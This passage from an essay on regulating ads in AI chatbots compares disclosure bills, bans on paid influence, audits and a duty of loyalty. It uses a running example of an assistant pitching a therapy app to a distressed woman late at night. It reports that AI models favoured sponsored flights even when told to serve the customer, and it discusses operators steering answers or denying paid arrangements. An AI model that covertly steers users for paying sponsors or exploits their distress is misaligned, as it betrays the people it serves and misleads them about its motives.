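OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from answers, and CIPPIC wants the law to require this. Its proposal would mandate separate systems for writing answers and choosing ads, with independent audits to check compliance. CIPPIC notes that OpenAI describes its present approach without committing to keep it. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned that commercial incentives could erode the early safeguards, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. An article published by the University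 of Sydney (2026) argues that commercial incentives eroded self-regulation in social media.

Ads are harder to separate from answers through earphones than on a screen, where they can appear below the answer. The assistant could play a tone, say "advertisement" and continue in a different voice. If it did that before mentioning the therapy app, it would satisfy the rule, but the ad would still reach the woman at 11:20 p.m.

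Keeping ads separate from an assistant's answers protects the answers from advertisers, but advertisers can still choose when the ads appear. The cinema coupons suggest that separation does little to reduce the effect of timing. They arrived as text messages, apart from any advice, and their timing still affected sales.

A weaker alternative is to allow paid content in answers but require a label. Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 25 August. It would require operators of assistants with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a commercial arrangement had influenced a response, including through a ranking or an omission. The disclosure would have to come before or with the paid content and name the kind of arrangement. A voice assistant couldn't lower its volume or change its pitch to make the disclosure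 less noticeable.

People could also ask whether any answer in a conversation was subject to a commercial arrangement, and an operator couldn't instruct its assistant to deny that one existed. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for up to $1,000 or their actual loss, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the $1,000 if the violation was deliberate. That would be a stronger remedy than Washington's act offers a patient who was frightened by an ad but lost no money.

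*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose Paid Content* (2026), from the congressman's office, partly bases its case for the bill on research in which AI models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. The bill would require that sponsorship to be disclosed, but in the book experiment, labels on persuasive recommendations did little to change people's choices. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, also argues that disclosure isn't enough, because an assistant can steer people by choosing which topics to emphasise.

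The bill would not restrict timing, so the assistant could make the therapy offer at any time if it said that the app's maker was paying. The disclosure duty applies to a "response". The woman had asked for an alarm, so the offer was probably part of a response, but an operator might argue that an unprompted message is not one.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), another trade group, opposes labelling everything. Its voluntary framework mainly concerns ads made with AI, although it also calls for companies to identify chatbots as AI when people could mistake them for humans, according to MarTech's *IAB updates standard for disclosing AI in ads*. PPC Land reports that the second version, published on 18 August 2026, cites research from NYU Stern in which disclosing the use of AI cut an ad's click-through rate by 31.5%. That figure measures the effect of disclosing that AI helped make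 an ad, not that somebody paid for a recommendation. Fewer clicks also don't necessarily harm consumers, since some people who didn't click may have made a better decision.

### Banning paid influence inside answers

Snyder states a stricter principle, that commercial content should not influence, or appear to influence, an assistant's core responses. As a law, it would bar the assistant from including the therapy offer in its answer about the alarm. The assistant could mention the sunscreen sale only if the pharmacy hadn't paid for the mention.

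Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, argues for ads in chatbots because people can challenge a vague claim in conversation and ask for details before they spend money. This argument could count against a ban, but Stuff also says that ads shouldn't change what a trusted assistant recommends. The argument works better for a clearly separate ad that can answer questions, such as OpenAI's Sponsored Agent, than for an answer that somebody has paid to alter.

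The ban's biggest problem is that it covers only paid promotion. If the assistant's developer owned the therapy app, it could still promote the app at 11:20 p.m. without taking money from anyone. The state bans on selling precise location data have a similar gap, because a company can still use the data for its own ads. So does Magaziner's bill, which defines sponsored content as the result of an arrangement with a third party. The location bans support a clear prohibition, but they also show that its reach depends on how the law defines a sale.

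Outsiders can also influence an assistant's answers without paying its developer. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Jingyi Qiu and Qiaozhu Mei of the University of Michigan cite research in which website owners made their pages up to about 40% more visible in AI answers by adding citations, quotations and statistics. In another test, manipulated web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. They argue that each source of influence needs its own remedy: disclosure for paid ads, competition law for a company's own products, and better security against outside manipulation.

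The FTC may already have some power over hidden influence. In a proposed policy statement, it warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with certain state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The statement isn't about advertising, but it would be odd to treat that steering as deceptive and still allow companies to steer outputs secretly for advertisers.

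### Measuring what the money changed

To enforce a ban on paid influence, a regulator has to know what the assistant would have done without the payment. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as exactly that difference:

effect = P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

Here *x* is the promoted product, *u* is the user's preferences and *c* is the context, such as the conversation so far. P is the probability that the assistant recommends the product or the user selects it. The symbol *π* stands for the commercial intervention, and ∅ for no intervention. The word "do" means someone deliberately switches the intervention on or off. Comparing sponsored conversations with unsponsored ones would be misleading, because advertisers may pay mostly for conversations with people who already want the product.

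Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 conversations with and without the therapy company's payment. If the assistant recommends the app 300 times with the payment and 120 times without it, the payment raises the recommendation rate by 18 percentage points. Its effect on subscriptions could be much smaller, and measuring that would require a trial with real people.

Qiu and Mei distinguish four kinds of influence, in order of how hard they are to detect:

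1. mentioning a product;
2. framing a subject, such as emphasising vitamin deficiency when somebody asks about tiredness, because a supplement maker has paid;
3. steering what the user does next, for example by choosing one travel site's booking tool over another's;
4. shaping what the user prefers over months of conversations.

They put suggestions that an assistant schedules on its own initiative partly in the third group. For this kind of influence they split the probability into two parts:

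P(*x* | *u*, *c*) = Σ P(*x* | *u*, *c*′) × P(*c*′ | *u*, *c*)

The sum is over every possible next situation *c*′. If *c*′ is the situation in which a suggestion arrives, we can use the formula to separate the effect of timing from that of wording.

In an invented example, the woman has a 12% chance of subscribing if she hears the suggestion late at night and a 4% chance if she hears the same words the next afternoon. Without payment, the assistant would wait until the afternoon nine times out of ten, so her overall chance of subscribing is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%. With payment, it speaks at night eight times out of ten, which more than doubles her chance to 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 4% = 10.4%.

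Qiu and Mei argue that trustworthy commercial influence must be ethically permissible and meet three practical requirements. First, users, auditors or regulators must be able to tell that the influence occurred and where. Second, the system must make it possible to estimate the influence's effect. Third, users or auditors must be able to discount the influence, opt out of it or reverse it. The therapy offer would probably fail the first requirement for the woman herself, since she couldn't tell even from a "Sponsored" label that the payment had changed when the offer was made.

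The size of the effect doesn't show whether the influence was harmful. The pharmacy's payment might have a large effect because the assistant wouldn't have mentioned sunscreen without it, yet the customer saves $5. The therapy company's payment would have no effect if an unpaid assistant would have suggested the same app at the same time, but people might still object to anyone profiting from that moment.

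The baseline may also be hard to find. A developer can switch off a single sponsor, but if the assistant was trained on years of sales data, there may be no version trained without that data to compare it with. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that they haven't formally established when these effects can be identified, and that their framework doesn't address the problems specific to medical, legal or financial advice.

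### Records of when and why

An outside auditor could estimate the effect of timing if the developer recorded when the assistant made each paid suggestion, which kinds of data triggered it, who paid, and what the assistant would have done without the payment.

None of the current proposals goes that far. Magaziner's bill would require an internal registry of commercial arrangements, updated in real time. It would list the deal with the therapy company but not the hour of any message. CIPPIC wants public ad repositories like those the DSA requires. These would show the ad but not the user's state when she heard it. Barcay wants companies to disclose what their systems optimise for. That would reveal, for example, whether the assistant earned credit for a subscription sold within an hour or for one the customer still used after three months.

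California's SB 1119, a 2026 bill on children's chatbots, is a precedent for outside audits. It would require independent audits every year, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists the bill as having passed the state Senate.

Auditors would need patterns more than explanations of individual offers, because software that learns by trial and error may have no reason that a person can read. Suppose auditors find in the logs that an assistant made therapy offers on 2% of ordinary evenings and 30% of evenings after a medical appointment. Perhaps nobody designed that pattern, but the company could no longer claim to be unaware of it after reading the audit. That would help a European regulator establish the awareness that Article 9(c) requires.

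The most serious objection is that the log would be sensitive. The assistant would have to keep a record of the woman's unsteady voice that it might otherwise have deleted by morning, and a hacker could steal that record or a court could demand it. Logging only broad categories, such as "voice" and "calendar", and deleting them after each audit would reduce the risk but also make the log less informative. Auditors could avoid using real users' data by setting up test accounts, like those in the audit of ChatGPT's ads, with invented calendars and recordings of calm and distressed speech.

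LinkedIn's case supports this proposal, because outsiders could inspect its targeting options and got one removed. The DSA's wider record on transparency is less encouraging. An audit also can't stop the first therapy offer, because it finds the pattern only afterwards.

### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers must put the interests of the people they advise ahead of their own. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold personal data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Barcay wants something similar for at least some AI assistants, so that people can get help from a system that doesn't also serve advertisers' interests.

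Financial regulators may be the first to set rules for these assistants. In July 2026, Sheldon Mills, executive director of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recommended that the agency examine whether assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude need financial regulation, according to The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026). Regulated financial advisers in Britain already have to act in their clients' best interests.

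For the therapy offer, a court could ask whether a loyal adviser would have made the same suggestion at the same time. A friend who knew about the appointment might have asked how it went, or told the woman to get some sleep. If the friend thought she needed therapy, they would probably also mention free services and let her decide the next day. Offering her a $60 subscription at 11:20 p.m. would be hard to defend, even if she had agreed to targeted ads.

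Lina Khan and David Pozen gave the best-known reply to Balkin in 2019. They argued that managers of a company funded by advertising would owe loyalty to two groups with opposing interests, its users and the shareholders whose profits depend on influencing those users. If courts enforced the duty to users strictly, it might effectively ban much of the advertising business. If they didn't, companies could call themselves loyal and change nothing.

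InMarket's shopping-list app is the closest advertising case to an AI assistant, because it served both its users and InMarket's advertisers. The case shows why someone might want a duty of loyalty, but it doesn't test whether one would work, because the FTC alleged deception and unfairness rather than a breach of such a duty.

Developers would also have to find a way to make an assistant loyal to the user. In the flight experiments, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about a quarter of the time even when told to act only in the customer's interest, a record that could lead a regulator to question a human adviser.

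### What each rule would cost the beachgoer

| Rule | Therapy app at 11:20 p.m. | Sunscreen for the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent | Allowed if she agreed earlier | Lost if she refused |
| No selling to people in distress | Blocked if the software recognises distress | Allowed, unless the software mistakes tiredness for distress |
| No selling at night | Blocked until morning | Delayed until morning |
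| Ads apart from answers | Allowed as a separate ad | Allowed, with a short interruption |
| Label on paid answers | Allowed; the label doesn't reveal the trigger | Allowed, with a few extra words |
| No paid influence in answers | Blocked, unless it is a separate ad or the developer owns the app | Blocked if the pharmacy pays |
| Logs and audits | Delivered, but an auditor may find the pattern | Delivered, with a record of what triggered it |
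| Duty of loyalty | Probably blocked | Allowed if the price is good and she needs it |

A broadly worded ban on health ads, rather than on ads at certain moments, might cover the sunscreen along with the therapy app, because the US Food and Drug Administration regulates sunscreen as a non-prescription drug.

The duty of loyalty gives the most sensible results in the two cases, but it also requires the most from the developer. Before mentioning the sale, the assistant would have to consider whether the woman already had sunscreen and whether another shop sold it for less. A developer might decide that a small fee from the pharmacy wasn't worth the legal risk and drop such reminders.

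A night-time ban is much cruder, but it would do little harm here. The pharmacy will probably still have the sunscreen at seven, and the assistant can mention it at breakfast. The therapy company can also wait until morning, when she may be better able to decide whether she wants a subscription. The delay would do more harm if she had to leave at five, or if she were locked out and needed a locksmith. An exception for help that people ask for would cover the locksmith, and also the sunscreen if she had told the assistant to watch for a sale.
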